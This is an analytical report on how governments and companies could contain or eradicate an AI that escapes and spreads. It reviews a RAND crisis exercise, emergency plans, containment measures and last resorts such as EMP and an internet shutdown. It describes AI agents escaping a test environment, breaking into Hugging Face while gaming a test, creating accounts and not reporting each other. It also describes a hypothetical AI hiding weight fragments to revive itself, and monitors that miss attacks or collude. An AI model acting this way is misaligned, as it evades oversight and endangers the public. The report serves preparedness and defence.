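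How officials disconnect a system can affect whether the service it provides continues. If a water company cuts its pumps off from the internet, the supply will stop unless staff can run them by hand. This is why the manual controls and backup systems that the players requested matter so much for recovery. They particularly wanted backups for finance, food and health care. Such backups would make a shutdown easier to survive and give engineers clean systems to restart from. They would have to stay off the main networks until the restart, or the agents could infect them too.

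The players may have known so little partly because of who was invited. RAND invited current officials from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies, but its list does not include Homeland Security or the Department of Energy, whose staff would know more about power plants and waterworks. The European exercises revealed a similar problem, however. Shamir and colleagues report that national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their critical infrastructure was to attacks using AI, so officials could not decide what to protect first. Officials also lost time debating whether the events amounted to a national crisis.

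Both sets of players would have had to rely heavily on AI companies. In America, players noted that most AI experts work in the private sector and that the owners of affected networks would have to provide information. In Europe, officials had to depend on the developer's account of its own model, which could be biased. A developer may also not know what its AI is doing, as happened at OpenAI in July.

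Some players in every run also wanted to keep developing AI during the crisis because they thought only AI-based defences could cope with AI-based attacks. Hugging Face's use of AI to analyse the July intrusion supports their view. But AI development needs the same data centres that other measures would isolate, and officials would have to trust the defending AI. Officials would also need to decide beforehand which computers to keep running for defence and how to protect them, because an attacker would have a strong reason to target those first.

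In the second turn, players looked for ways to strike back at the agents. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can disable electronics. Many doubted that any response would still work once the agents had spread so far. They thought the United States needed to have a detailed plan in place before a crisis for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and that nobody had prepared one.

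### What four scripted runs can show

Smith and colleagues do not estimate how likely the attack is or how likely any response is to work. RAND's team chose the loss-of-control scenario because its effects could be so large, and acknowledges that nobody knows how such a loss might happen. Rich Girven of RAND describes the series' purpose as "not prediction but preparedness". The players' doubts about recovery are therefore opinions about a fictional case, though some came from people who have held the relevant jobs.

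RAND also chose the players, partly for their interest in AI and partly on recommendations from its own experts and earlier invitees. People who think a rogue AI is impossible were probably less likely to come. A group with more sceptics might have spent longer looking for a human culprit, and one with more engineers might have found better ways to disconnect a power plant.

All four groups took an interest in shutdowns, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because RAND's script presented a shutdown of digital systems as an option under consideration in the first turn, and the players discussed courses of action that their fictional staffs had prepared. Their doubts about carrying out a shutdown are better evidence, because players who were following the script would have had less reason to raise them. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs,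 so the four runs were not exact repeats.

Because RAND wrote both turns in advance, the exercise can't show whether a better decision in the first turn would have stopped the agents. Whether players isolated data centres immediately or did nothing, they would have faced much the same worldwide spread a week later. Smith and colleagues plan to give future players some of the missing tools, such as rapid attribution, and see which help. That would be a more useful test, although whoever writes the script would still have to decide how well each tool works.

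The script also leaves out self-improvement. The agents spread and take over factories, but they do not redesign themselves, so what players learn about them stays true. The players' ideas included capturing a copy of the agents' model to study it. If the agents were improving themselves, those still at large might no longer have a weakness by the time analysts found it in the copy. Agents that doubled their software efficiency every month would be about 19 percent more efficient than the copy after a week. *AI 2027* assumes a faster pace for September 2027, with a year of algorithmic progress every week. If a normal year brings two doublings, agents improving at that pace would be about four times as efficient as the copy after a week.

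## Emergency plans for containing an AI before it spreads

In RAND's exercise, officials faced agents that had already spread around the world. But a rogue AI would probably start on one company's computers, where stopping it would cause far less disruption. An emergency plan is mainly meant to make people act at that stage, when they still know very little about the threat.

### The price of waiting

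If an AI model escapes from its test environment and starts copying itself to other computers, people have to switch off more computers the further it spreads.

| Where the AI is running | What people must switch off | Who can decide | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|---|
| One data centre | The AI's machines, or the whole building | The developer and the data centre's operator | The building's other customers |
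| One company's network | The company's servers, accounts and outside connections | The company's managers and its cloud providers | Its staff and customers |
| Many networks | Cloud regions, links between organisations, and robots or vehicles the AI could control | Each network's owner, or a government if the law gives it the power | Anyone who relies on those networks, for example for payments or deliveries |
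| Networks worldwide | Networks, and possibly power and factories, in many countries | National leaders, who would have to act together | Up to billions of people |

The disruption needed to contain an AI grows faster than the number of copies. While the AI is in one data centre, the operator may know which machines it is using and can switch off only those. Once it is in many networks, nobody can list the infected machines, so people have to disconnect whole networks, including the healthy parts. By then the incident has probably grown from what Stix and colleagues call a Deviation into a Bounded loss of control. More owners also have to agree to disconnect, and the AI keeps spreading while they decide.

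Gruetzemacher expects the cost of containing an AI to jump once it leaves the first data centre, because one that can run in two or three can probably run in many more places. The period before that, when containment costs less, is the "self-exfiltration window", in which a capable AI has begun to operate independently but still needs computers that people can identify.

This makes it worthwhile to act on weak evidence. Suppose a stop costs C₁ now and C₂ once the AI has spread. An alarm is genuine with probability *p*, and a genuine rogue AI spreads before anyone confirms the alarm with probability *s*. Waiting then has an expected cost of about *p* × *s* × C₂, so stopping now is cheaper if

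p > C₁ / (s × C₂)

If stopping a test run costs $1 million, disconnecting many networks costs $1 billion and *s* is 10 percent, people should stop the run once the chance that the alarm is genuine reaches 1 percent. OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the run after the alert in June 2026, about two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Stopping an AI whenever the chance of a real emergency reaches 1 percent can mean up to 99 false alarms for every real one. People will tolerate this only if stops are routine and managers don't blame the person who orders one.

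### What the plans cover

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), divides the problem into detection, escalation and containment, and finds gaps in all three. Governments and companies do not agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control, or which signs should worry them. Detection depends mostly on AI developers testing and monitoring their own models, with few outside checks. A model may behave differently in a test than in use. If a developer has published the weights, other people can modify and run the model without anyone monitoring it.

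Somani and colleagues want governments to agree on warning signs and keep track of computing resources. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) had already proposed closer government oversight inside laboratories. They imagined a company whose AI speeds up research tenfold until nobody can control the process, while some worried employees don't know whom in government to tell. They therefore proposed regular government interviews with employees, resident inspectors like those in nuclear safety, and a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies. These measures suit runaway AI better than pre-release testing, because a self-improving AI could become dangerous while it is still in the laboratory.

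Gruetzemacher does not cover detection and argues that it may be easier for catastrophic incidents than for small ones. That is probably true, but an incident that is easy to recognise may already be past the stage when it could be contained with little effort.

After detection, responders have to decide how serious the incident is. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. The scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* could supply one. At its Level 5, corrective measures no longer work and few options for containment remain, so responders would have to act well before then. The lower levels are mostly based on the number of incidents in products already in use, so they would give better warning of a fault that appears in many products than of a runaway that starts with an unreleased model.

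Gruetzemacher ties each level of severity to particular measures. Class 0 measures disrupt at most one data centre. Class 1 measures include shutting down cloud regions, cutting networks and disabling robots. Class 2 measures shut down power and factories, and require very strong evidence and approval at the highest political level. Gruetzemacher admits that such evidence may not arrive quickly and suggests that operators might need a protocol for going ahead if they cannot reach anyone in charge. That rule seems dangerous for a power grid, because an ordinary communications failure could lead to a deliberate blackout.

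The framework also treats accidents and adversaries differently. An accident might involve many AI systems reacting to each other too fast for people to follow, as trading programs do in a market crash. For this, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that act at once and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading or the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. If a circuit breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected. If an AI is working to undermine human control, people should escalate deliberately and keep each measure in place until they confirm that the threat is gone.

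But people may not know at first which kind of incident they face. The attack on Hugging Face looked hostile, for example, but the agents were mostly trying to pass a test. In either case, an automatic stop is the better first response as long as the stop affects only one data centre. Responders can then decide how carefully to lift it.

Somani and colleagues recommend rapid, flexible containment measures and warn that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough. They add that containment may fail if the AI already controls significant resources. Gruetzemacher would target what an AI needs to keep operating, which at a global scale includes data centres, networks, robots, factories and power.

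Gruetzemacher covers eradication, or "threat neutralization", in more detail and gives an example of how hard it could be. In the example, an AI splits its weights into pieces and hides them on phones and other consumer devices before people contain it. It also leaves a program that monitors the news and uses the pieces to restart the AI when reports suggest that governments are lifting restrictions. The revived AI might run extremely slowly, but it could use what it had learned from its failed attempt. Eradication is easier if the AI never leaves one data centre, because the operator can erase every disk.

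### China's four phases

Chinese authorities have added AI to the emergency system that covers natural disasters, serious accidents and epidemics, and the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) divides the system's work into four phases. Officials try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, watch for signs that one is coming, respond when it happens, and afterwards manage the recovery. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI. The guidelines distinguish ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

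Zhang and colleagues concentrate on the first two phases, and say they are more interested in preventing emergencies than in responding to them. They want China to require leading AI developers to state in advance which capabilities would be dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. Voluntary promises to do this may not last. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, which Zhang and colleagues see as a reason to write such policies into law.

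For the response phase, Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers restrict access to the dangerous model and that cloud companies withdraw the hardware it needs to spread. For recovery, they mostly suggest learning lessons through exercises and blame-free investigations. They do not explain how to find hidden copies or restart damaged services. China's emergency system gives officials defined responsibilities, which RAND's American players would have liked, but the measures Zhang and colleagues describe would not be enough to stop a runaway AI.

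### Power, networks, access and backups

Cutting the power to a data centre is the bluntest and most reliable local measure, because no software runs without electricity. Staff also have to shut off the backup batteries and generators, and they need to be able to do it by hand in case the AI controls the building's systems. The AI's weights remain on the disks, so it may come back if someone restarts the machines unchanged. Cutting the power also doesn't stop copies running elsewhere.

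Self-improvement could give those copies more places to hide. Suppose a model needs 64 chips to run, and people have shut down every group of chips that large. If its efficiency doubles and its memory needs halve, it can run on 32 chips. After five such doublings, it needs only two. If each doubling takes six months, the improvement hardly matters during a two-week response. If each takes a week, people have to worry about much smaller groups of chips within days.

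But an AI also needs computing power to redesign itself, so each large data centre that people switch off may slow its improvement as well as its spread.

To isolate a network, engineers can unplug its outside connections or use software to block the traffic. The AI may keep running inside, but it can't send out copies or give orders to other machines. A software block fails if the AI finds a flaw in it. In July, a repair by OpenAI kept the company's agents off the internet for less than two days. Engineers can repair the flaws they know about, but a more capable successor may find others. Unplugging the cables avoids this problem, although it also stops legitimate traffic and the engineers' own remote access.

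Revoking access means cancelling the passwords, keys and accounts that the AI uses. This is quick and causes little disruption if defenders know which ones to cancel. But an AI with administrator rights can create new accounts, as OpenAI's agents did. Suppose defenders can find and cancel up to 500 stolen or fake accounts a day, and the AI initially obtains 200 a day. If the AI's rate doubles every week, it overtakes them after about nine days. They could then cancel every account at once, but this would lock out doctors and bank staff along with the AI. It also wouldn't stop an AI that can get in through software flaws without logging in.

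After shutting a machine down, engineers can erase it and restore its software and data from a backup. The backup has to date from before the AI got in, and they have to fix the security hole it used before they reconnect the machine. OpenAI began to stop its tests 54 days after its agents first reached the internet. A company that kept backups for only 30 days might have no clean copy left if an intruder had been in its systems for 54 days.

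Older backups are safer but lose more recent work. They also bring back old flaws, which the AI may have become better at finding. Gruetzemacher recommends restarting machines in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until engineers confirm that the threat is gone. This would reduce the risk but keep services down for longer.

### Reporting an incident and stopping it

The American and European rules that Zhang and colleagues describe include deadlines for reporting AI incidents.

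| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Incidents with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways |
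| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days | As above |

These deadlines are short by regulatory standards, but a fast-spreading AI could copy itself many times before they pass. If the number of copies doubles every day, there will be eight times as many after 72 hours and 32 times as many after five days. A company also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. In July, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI established that its own agents were responsible.

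To shut down a runaway AI, an official who receives a report still needs legal authority over the machines and a way to reach the people who run them. Colgan and colleagues found that American officials had no quick and lawful way to cut the power to a rogue AI. The RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, which may make companies more careful beforehand but won't stop a runaway in progress. In the first hours, usually only the company that runs the AI will be able to act, so a reporting duty may be most useful for giving the company a reason to look for trouble.

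China offers a small example of officials acting as well as collecting reports. In early 2026, Chinese companies and local governments rapidly adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. A national cybersecurity body warned that the agent could misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important production data. Central regulators then moved to restrict its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. But restricting a program in organisations the state controls is much easier than removing an AI that is spreading by itself.

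Arrangements between countries are less definite. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 on a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). These are "SI incidents" in the White House's text, after "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, wants each government to be able to alert the other quickly when one of its country's models is involved in a serious incident. But public statements in mid-November still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

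When the two leaders met on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent later said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Even if both countries keep to the agreement, it would not apply to a rogue AI on civilian computers.

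A believable warning could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but the published wording does not commit either country to switching anything off. Gruetzemacher argues that a country could manage a widely spread AI only by getting other countries' cooperation or violating their sovereignty.

The think tank Chatham House suggests that international organisations could prepare without waiting for a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI, and a UN office could draw up protocols for cross-border incidents. That would probably be faster than negotiating a treaty, but governments and companies would still have to disconnect systems themselves.

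### Hardening infrastructure in advance

People can make infrastructure harder for an AI to take over by preparing it in advance. Gruetzemacher argues that defenders can rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent AI can't get around, so they don't have to outsmart it. For example, a robot's hardware could stop the robot unless it regularly receives a new authorisation code from computers under human control. If the codes depend on a secret 128-bit key, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. A computer that tried a trillion trillion keys every second would need about ten million years to try them all.

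A clever AI would look for a flaw in the robot's hardware, steal the key or trick someone into issuing a code, rather than try every possible key. Gruetzemacher aims to block the attacks that work reliably, so that the AI has to use ones that might fail. For example, restarting a power plant after an emergency shutdown could require two people to prove their identity in person. If an AI has a 10 percent chance of fooling each of them independently, it has only a 1 percent chance of fooling both. If its chance with each person rises to 70 percent, it fools both about half the time. Safeguards that rely on people therefore weaken as AI becomes more persuasive, even if the key stays as hard to guess.

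The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* criticises RAND's work on such defences for relying on existing safeguards that are unsafe. One is the air gap, which keeps a computer off outside networks, but the Stuxnet worm crossed one to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme. People wrote Stuxnet, and a much more capable attacker might find routes that nobody has imagined. The post still favours hardening, partly because it would also protect people from open models whose users have removed the safety training.

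The criticism is a good reason not to rely on hardening alone, but a defence that eventually fails can still gain time. If an AI starts as one copy and the number of copies doubles every day, there are 64 after six days. If hardening slows each doubling to three days, there are only four, and the responders may be able to find them all. Hardening would do much less against an AI like Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, which gains control because people trust it and give it access.

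Gruetzemacher also hopes that strong defences would deter an AI from attempting a takeover, since it could not be confident of success. Deterrence requires that the AI plan ahead and have something to lose by failing. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that an AI expecting its developers to replace it soon may take large risks anyway.

Governments may have reason to pay for some of this even if they think runaway AI is unlikely. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI incidents to become common as companies connect AI agents to already complex systems. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems because nobody can foresee how failures will combine. Countries that recover well from such accidents would keep more of AI's benefits, and Jackson thinks they could overtake rivals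 that developed advanced AI first.

Separate backups and manual controls would be useful in both an ordinary accident and an AI runaway. But preparing for accidents could leave gaps that a rogue AI could exploit. If a country hardens 95 of its 100 power stations, it is fairly safe from random failures, but a rogue AI can look for the other five.

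## Last resorts against an AI that has spread worldwide

If hardening and early containment both fail, people may face an AI that runs on computers in many countries, with nobody able to list them all. Proposals for this case tend to be drastic, such as shutting down the internet or detonating nuclear weapons in space to destroy electronics. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, assessed three such proposals in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) and found none of them reliable.

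Vermeer considered only measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. This excludes cutting power to particular data centres and anything that needs long negotiations. He assumed that the AI is an imminent and catastrophic threat and might be able to keep running without people to maintain it, so his findings apply to the worst case. They also overlap with other work on the subject, since he co-wrote the report on RAND's crisis exercise and Gruetzemacher reviewed his paper.

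### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion above the atmosphere can damage electronics over a wide area without exposing anyone on the ground to blast or radiation. *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP)* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010) explains that gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons off molecules in the upper air. The Earth's magnetic field turns these electrons the same way, so they form an electric current, which sends out an electromagnetic wave as the current in a radio mast does. The wave reaches every place within sight of the explosion and lasts about a millionth of a second.

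When the wave meets a piece of metal, it produces a voltage along the metal roughly equal to the field strength multiplied by the metal's length. The standard figure for the strongest field is 50,000 volts per metre, so a conductor one centimetre long picks up about 500 volts, whereas modern electronics run on a few volts.

Few devices would be exposed to the strongest field. In Savage and colleagues' sample explosion, the field averages 10.4 percent of its maximum over the affected area. Buildings weaken the pulse further. Vermeer cites an estimate that metal siding without windows cuts the field to a tenth, while brick and concrete give less protection.

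| Where the device is | Field (volts per metre) | Voltage on 1 cm of metal | Voltage on 10 cm of metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors, where the pulse is strongest | 50,000 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Outdoors, at the average strength | 5,200 | 52 | 520 |
| In a metal-sided building, where the pulse is strongest | 5,000 | 50 | 500 |
| In a metal-sided building, at the average strength | 520 | 5 | 52 |

These figures leave out the direction the metal points and the protection against static electricity built into many devices. They also leave out cables that run in from outside, which can carry a far larger surge into the building. Transformer Technology's *EPRI report reveals existing tech would protect U.S. grid against electromagnetic pulses* (2019) describes laboratory tests in which the devices that protect power lines generally withstood direct exposure to the pulse, but surges in connecting cables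 could damage or disrupt electronic equipment.

A slow pulse follows the fast one, and it is much weaker but lasts longer. Horton (2019), in *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview*, puts it at tens of volts per kilometre in the worst location. That is less than a thousandth of a volt on a centimetre of metal, but thousands of volts on a power line 100 kilometres long. Both pulses therefore do the most damage to systems with long wires, such as power grids and telephone networks. They do the least damage to computers in solid buildings with good surge protection, and since many data centres fit that description, the pulses are poorly suited to attacking an AI.

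The pulse could still deprive the AI of electricity, but experts disagree about how badly it would damage the grid. EPRI, a research institute that works for the electricity industry, ran the tests on grid equipment. According to EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, damage to critical substation equipment is unlikely to cause a long nationwide blackout, though it could cause substantial disruption. When EPRI assessed the slow pulse alone, it found that the grid could collapse across several states or more, but not nationwide in any of its scenarios. OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019), written in support of a task force on electromagnetic defence, presents counterpoints to EPRI's conclusions.

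Neither answer supports using a pulse. If EPRI is right, much of the AI's power supply would survive, and if its critics are right, people would also lose power for a long time and many could die.

The only direct experience of a nuclear electromagnetic pulse dates from 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union tested weapons at high altitude. One American test, Starfish Prime, knocked out streetlights and telephone service in Hawaii, more than 1,000 miles away, according to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI*. Electronics then relied on vacuum tubes and bulky relays, and Savage and colleagues expect modern equipment to suffer more. Nobody has exposed a modern city or a large data centre to a real pulse, and Vermeer sees no practical way to learn what the effects would be without setting one off.

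### Counting the explosions

An explosion at a higher altitude reaches a wider area but produces a weaker field. Vermeer estimates that a single explosion creates a field above 75 percent of its maximum strength over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, about the size of Iceland. The contiguous United States covers about 8 million square kilometres, so covering it would take about 80 explosions. Vermeer gives a range of 50 to 100.

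The world's land area is about 150 million square kilometres. Covering a tenth of it with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions, and covering all of it would take 1,500. These numbers assume that the areas covered by the explosions fit together perfectly. If each area were a circle, the circles would have to overlap to leave no gaps, which would take at least 21 percent more explosions. The 80 would become 97 and the 150 would become 181.

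Larger bombs would not reduce the number needed by much, because the peak field levels off above a certain explosive power. Fewer bombs would be needed if a weaker field could stop the AI, but nobody knows how strong the field must be. The figure of 100,000 square kilometres is also rough, because Vermeer worked it out from a diagram by Savage and colleagues.

The United States has far more than 150 nuclear warheads, so it has enough for the plan. But the warheads need suitable designs and missiles that can deliver them to the right places. The explosions also have to be spaced out, because each one ionises the air and the next pulse depends on the air having recovered. Nobody knows how long that takes. If 80 explosions over one country had to be an hour apart, they would take more than three days, giving the AI time to move copies of itself to protected machines.

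### Harm to people and the risk of nuclear war

Vermeer sets two conditions beyond having enough weapons and a pulse that damages enough computers. The attack must hurt the AI more than it hurts people's ability to fight the AI, and it must not provoke other countries into nuclear retaliation. If each of the four conditions independently had a 50 percent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be about 6 percent.

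To judge how much an electromagnetic pulse would harm each side, officials would have to predict what the AI and people could still do the next day. The AI might have backups or shielded robots that survive, and people would have to find them while their own telephones, computers and power stations were failing. The AI could also have prepared for the attack, since anyone can read about it. If the pulse knocks out 90 percent of the AI's computers but also the communications that people need to find the remaining 10 percent, it may leave people in a weaker position than before.

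The danger of retaliation is even harder to remove. Other governments would see American nuclear weapons explode overhead and their own infrastructure fail, as they would expect at the start of a nuclear attack. The United States could warn them, but a government planning a real first strike would have good reason to send the same reassuring message. High-altitude explosions can also affect the satellites and long-range communications that governments would need to check the message.

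The United States could lower this risk by using the pulse only over its own territory, but it would lose the worldwide reach that is the main reason to consider a pulse. Vermeer adds that if officials know which computers to target, cutting the power to a cluster of data centres, or even to a region, would probably be better.

### Shutting down the internet

The aim of shutting down the internet would be to stop an AI from copying itself to new computers and coordinating its existing copies. This would be difficult because no one runs the internet as a whole. It consists of roughly 200,000 separately managed networks, and its designers wanted it to keep working when parts fail.

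Networks on the internet find routes to each other by announcing to their neighbours which addresses they can reach, and the neighbours pass the information on. When a network's announcements disappear, other networks can no longer send it data. Vox attributes a huge Facebook outage in 2021 to an error in this system. If the largest carriers all withdrew their announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable.

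But most of these carriers are probably based outside the United States, and there is no published list of them. Monitoring systems would also detect a change on that scale and might reverse it automatically. If the shutdown worked anyway, people would lose their connections, while a capable AI might set up new routes through smaller networks that it controlled. Vermeer thinks this possibility makes the approach unrealistic against a highly capable AI.

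The domain name system translates the names people type into the numerical addresses computers use. Its top level consists of 13 root servers, which have nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Twelve organisations run them, nine with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer considers the domain name system the more manageable target because these organisations are few and all based in the United States or allied countries.

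Shutting down the root servers would take time to have an effect, because many other servers store addresses they have already looked up. After about a day, most lookups would probably fail. The AI could avoid the problem by storing numerical addresses itself. Addresses of the older, still common kind take up four bytes each, so a list of a million would be about as large as a digital photograph. Vermeer calls the domain name system "a solution to a human problem", and an AI that uses numerical addresses may barely need it.

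People could also try to shut down the internet by disconnecting its equipment. Networks connect to each other in buildings called internet exchange points, and undersea cables carry more than 99 percent of the traffic between continents. In 2025 there were over 1,500 active exchange points by one count, and more than 600 cables in use or planned. A small number of exchange points handle a large share of the traffic, so losing those would slow the internet badly. But satellites, connections within countries and the private cables of large technology companies would remain. A complete disconnection would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of nearly every government. Vermeer considers it infeasible with the internet as it is.

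A badly slowed internet could still delay the spread of a large model for weeks, but it would barely affect coordination between existing copies. If the AI's weights take up one terabyte, sending a copy takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second and about three months at one megabit per second. Even at the slower speed, a thousand-byte message takes less than a hundredth of a second to send. The delay would be shorter if the AI had made itself smaller or could send pieces of its weights over many connections at once.

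Vermeer expects an internet shutdown without preparation to cause massive economic harm, because payments, traffic control and industrial machinery all use the internet. The people hunting for the AI would also have to organise their work offline.

### AI against AI

Other software might be able to fight the AI without destroying anything people need. Vermeer describes two versions of this idea and thinks they are more likely to work than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown, but nobody has built either version.

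One last resort is "digital vermin", which Vermeer credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves from computer to computer, adapt to each new system and use up its processing power on pointless calculations. If they took 90 percent of the computing power on every machine they shared with a rogue AI, the AI would run at a tenth of its speed there. They might also slow its self-improvement. If the pace of its research were proportional to computing power, an improvement that would have taken one month would take ten months. But every other program on those machines would slow down too, including the ones that hospitals and power companies use.

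The vermin would also be hard to remove afterwards. Ideally they would contain a kill switch, but Vermeer treats this as optional, partly because the rogue AI could find the switch and use it against them. The switch could also break in programs that change themselves. Suppose there are 100 million copies and a chance change has broken the switch in one out of every million. When people use the switch, 100 copies survive, and all their descendants inherit the broken switch. Vox compares the idea to the cane toads brought to Australia in the 1930s to control beetles. The toads did little to the beetles but killed many other animals.

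Vermeer's other version is a "hunter/killer AI", which would search computers for the rogue and delete it, whereas the vermin only starve it of resources. The hunter would have to break into systems that the rogue already controls, defeat an opponent that adapts, and remain under human control throughout. Vermeer suspects that no AI could do all three. A tightly restricted hunter may lose to a rogue without restrictions, but giving it the same freedom as the rogue may soon leave people with two AIs that they can't control.

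The hunter would have an important advantage in computing power. Governments could give it whole data centres, while a rogue AI has to steal computing power in small amounts from well-defended machines. As with the chess handicap, this advantage could be large enough to make up for the restrictions. It disappears if the rogue has also taken over data centres.

The hunter would also need to recognise its target, and recent tests of AI monitors are not encouraging. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight attacks every time, 12 some of the time and 20 never. Running such a monitor more often would help with the 12 but not with the 20. The attacks were designed for the test, so the results may be worse than in ordinary use. But Anthropic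 was monitoring its own systems, whereas a hunter would have to search machines where the rogue could tamper with the evidence.

People could lose control of the hunter even if its instructions had no faults. If developers trained it by the same methods as the rogue, it might have similar goals, like the monitor in *AI 2027* that secretly works for the system it is meant to watch. In July 2026, none of OpenAI's agents reported the others to a human. Nate Soares, who thinks people could not recover from a superhuman AI, told Vox he broadly agreed with Vermeer's conclusions but was even more sceptical about using AI to control AI.

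### Stopping the spread and removing every copy

Vermeer distinguishes containing an AI from eradicating it. Even a perfect internet shutdown can only contain the AI, because every existing copy stays where it is. Digital vermin weaken the AI only while they are running. An electromagnetic pulse could in principle eradicate it, but would have to destroy every copy. If the AI had copies at 1,000 sites, and a pulse had an independent 99.9 percent chance of destroying each one, there would still be a 63 percent chance that at least one copy survived.

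Hunters can eradicate an AI only if they delete copies faster than the AI makes them. Suppose there are a million copies and the number doubles every day. If hunters delete 40 percent of the copies after each doubling, the total still grows by 20 percent a day. If they delete 60 percent, it shrinks by 20 percent a day, and after 62 days fewer than one copy would remain on average. If an internet shutdown stopped the copying, hunters deleting 60 percent a day would need only 16 days.

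This is a good argument for combining the measures, as Vermeer recommends. But the hunters also travel over the internet. If people shut it down first, they would have to carry the hunters to each infected site by hand, and deleting 60 percent of the copies in a day would probably be impossible. In Vermeer's example of a layered response, the hunters go out first, the shutdown follows, and the pulse is an absolute last resort. The hunters would then already be on many machines when the connections failed, but they would also be out of reach of anyone who wanted to correct or stop them.

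The AI would also adapt to each measure. If the hunters kept finding copies that behaved in a certain way, the surviving copies would be those that behaved differently. Removing the last few percent could take much longer than removing the first 90 percent, so the 16 days are a minimum.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing one is vital. He judges each tool by whether its assumptions are plausible, and gives no probability that it would succeed and no figure for the damage it would cause. He told Vox that if an AI did spread worldwide and turn against people, "we have only bad options left to us". He also said he thinks an AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction is unlikely, but that losing control of an AI is likely enough to prepare for.

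### If governments cooperate

That conclusion depends heavily on the rule that America must be able to act alone and at once. Vermeer acknowledges that other options could open up if governments planned together beforehand. Each government could then shut down the data centres and network connections on its own territory, where it has the authority and knows the operators. No country would need to attack another's infrastructure, so the danger of nuclear retaliation would be much smaller.

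Some governments might still fail to act. If ten governments have to act and each has an independent 90 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all ten act is only 35 percent. A government would also have a reason to hold back, because if it kept its data centres on while everyone else switched theirs off, it would avoid most of the disruption and still benefit if the AI were stopped. The governments would first have to agree that a rogue AI was responsible, and the players' advice in Smith and colleagues' exercise depended on that question.

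Partial cooperation would be more useful for containment than for eradication. If ten countries each hosted an equal share of the AI's computing power and nine of them switched off their shares, the AI would lose 90 percent of it. That could greatly slow its attacks and self-improvement, but the AI could still rebuild itself from the tenth country.

Governments could also build an off switch into the hardware. In 2024 the Center for New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only while they hold a valid licence, Axios reports. If an AI spread to such chips anywhere in the world, people could stop it by letting the licences lapse. Versions of the technology exist, but engineers would have to make them much harder to bypass, and the countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in every such chip.

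Such a licensing system could cover most AI chips quickly, because the world's stock of them has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If that continued, every new chip needed a licence and no old chips went out of use, licensed chips would make up 70 percent of the total after one year and 91 percent after two. The AI could still run on the older chips, and the licensing system, like a remote off switch for robots, would be a tempting target for attack.

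Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, are more hopeful about defences of this sort than Vermeer is about last resorts. Like Gruetzemacher, they rely on physical and mathematical limits, which engineers might use to delay even a superintelligent AI and make it more likely to be detected. Their view is compatible with Vermeer's view of last resorts, since a licence check in a chip might hold because engineers had years to design it, while someone who starts looking for a way to shut down the internet on the day of the attack has only hours.

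### If the AI needs large data centres

The prospects also improve if the AI can run only in a few large data centres. Responders could cut the power to those buildings, which would do far less harm than a pulse or an internet shutdown. Copies of the weights might survive on other disks, but they would be harmless until someone or something loaded them onto enough chips. Responders could watch the places with enough chips during the slow search for the disks.

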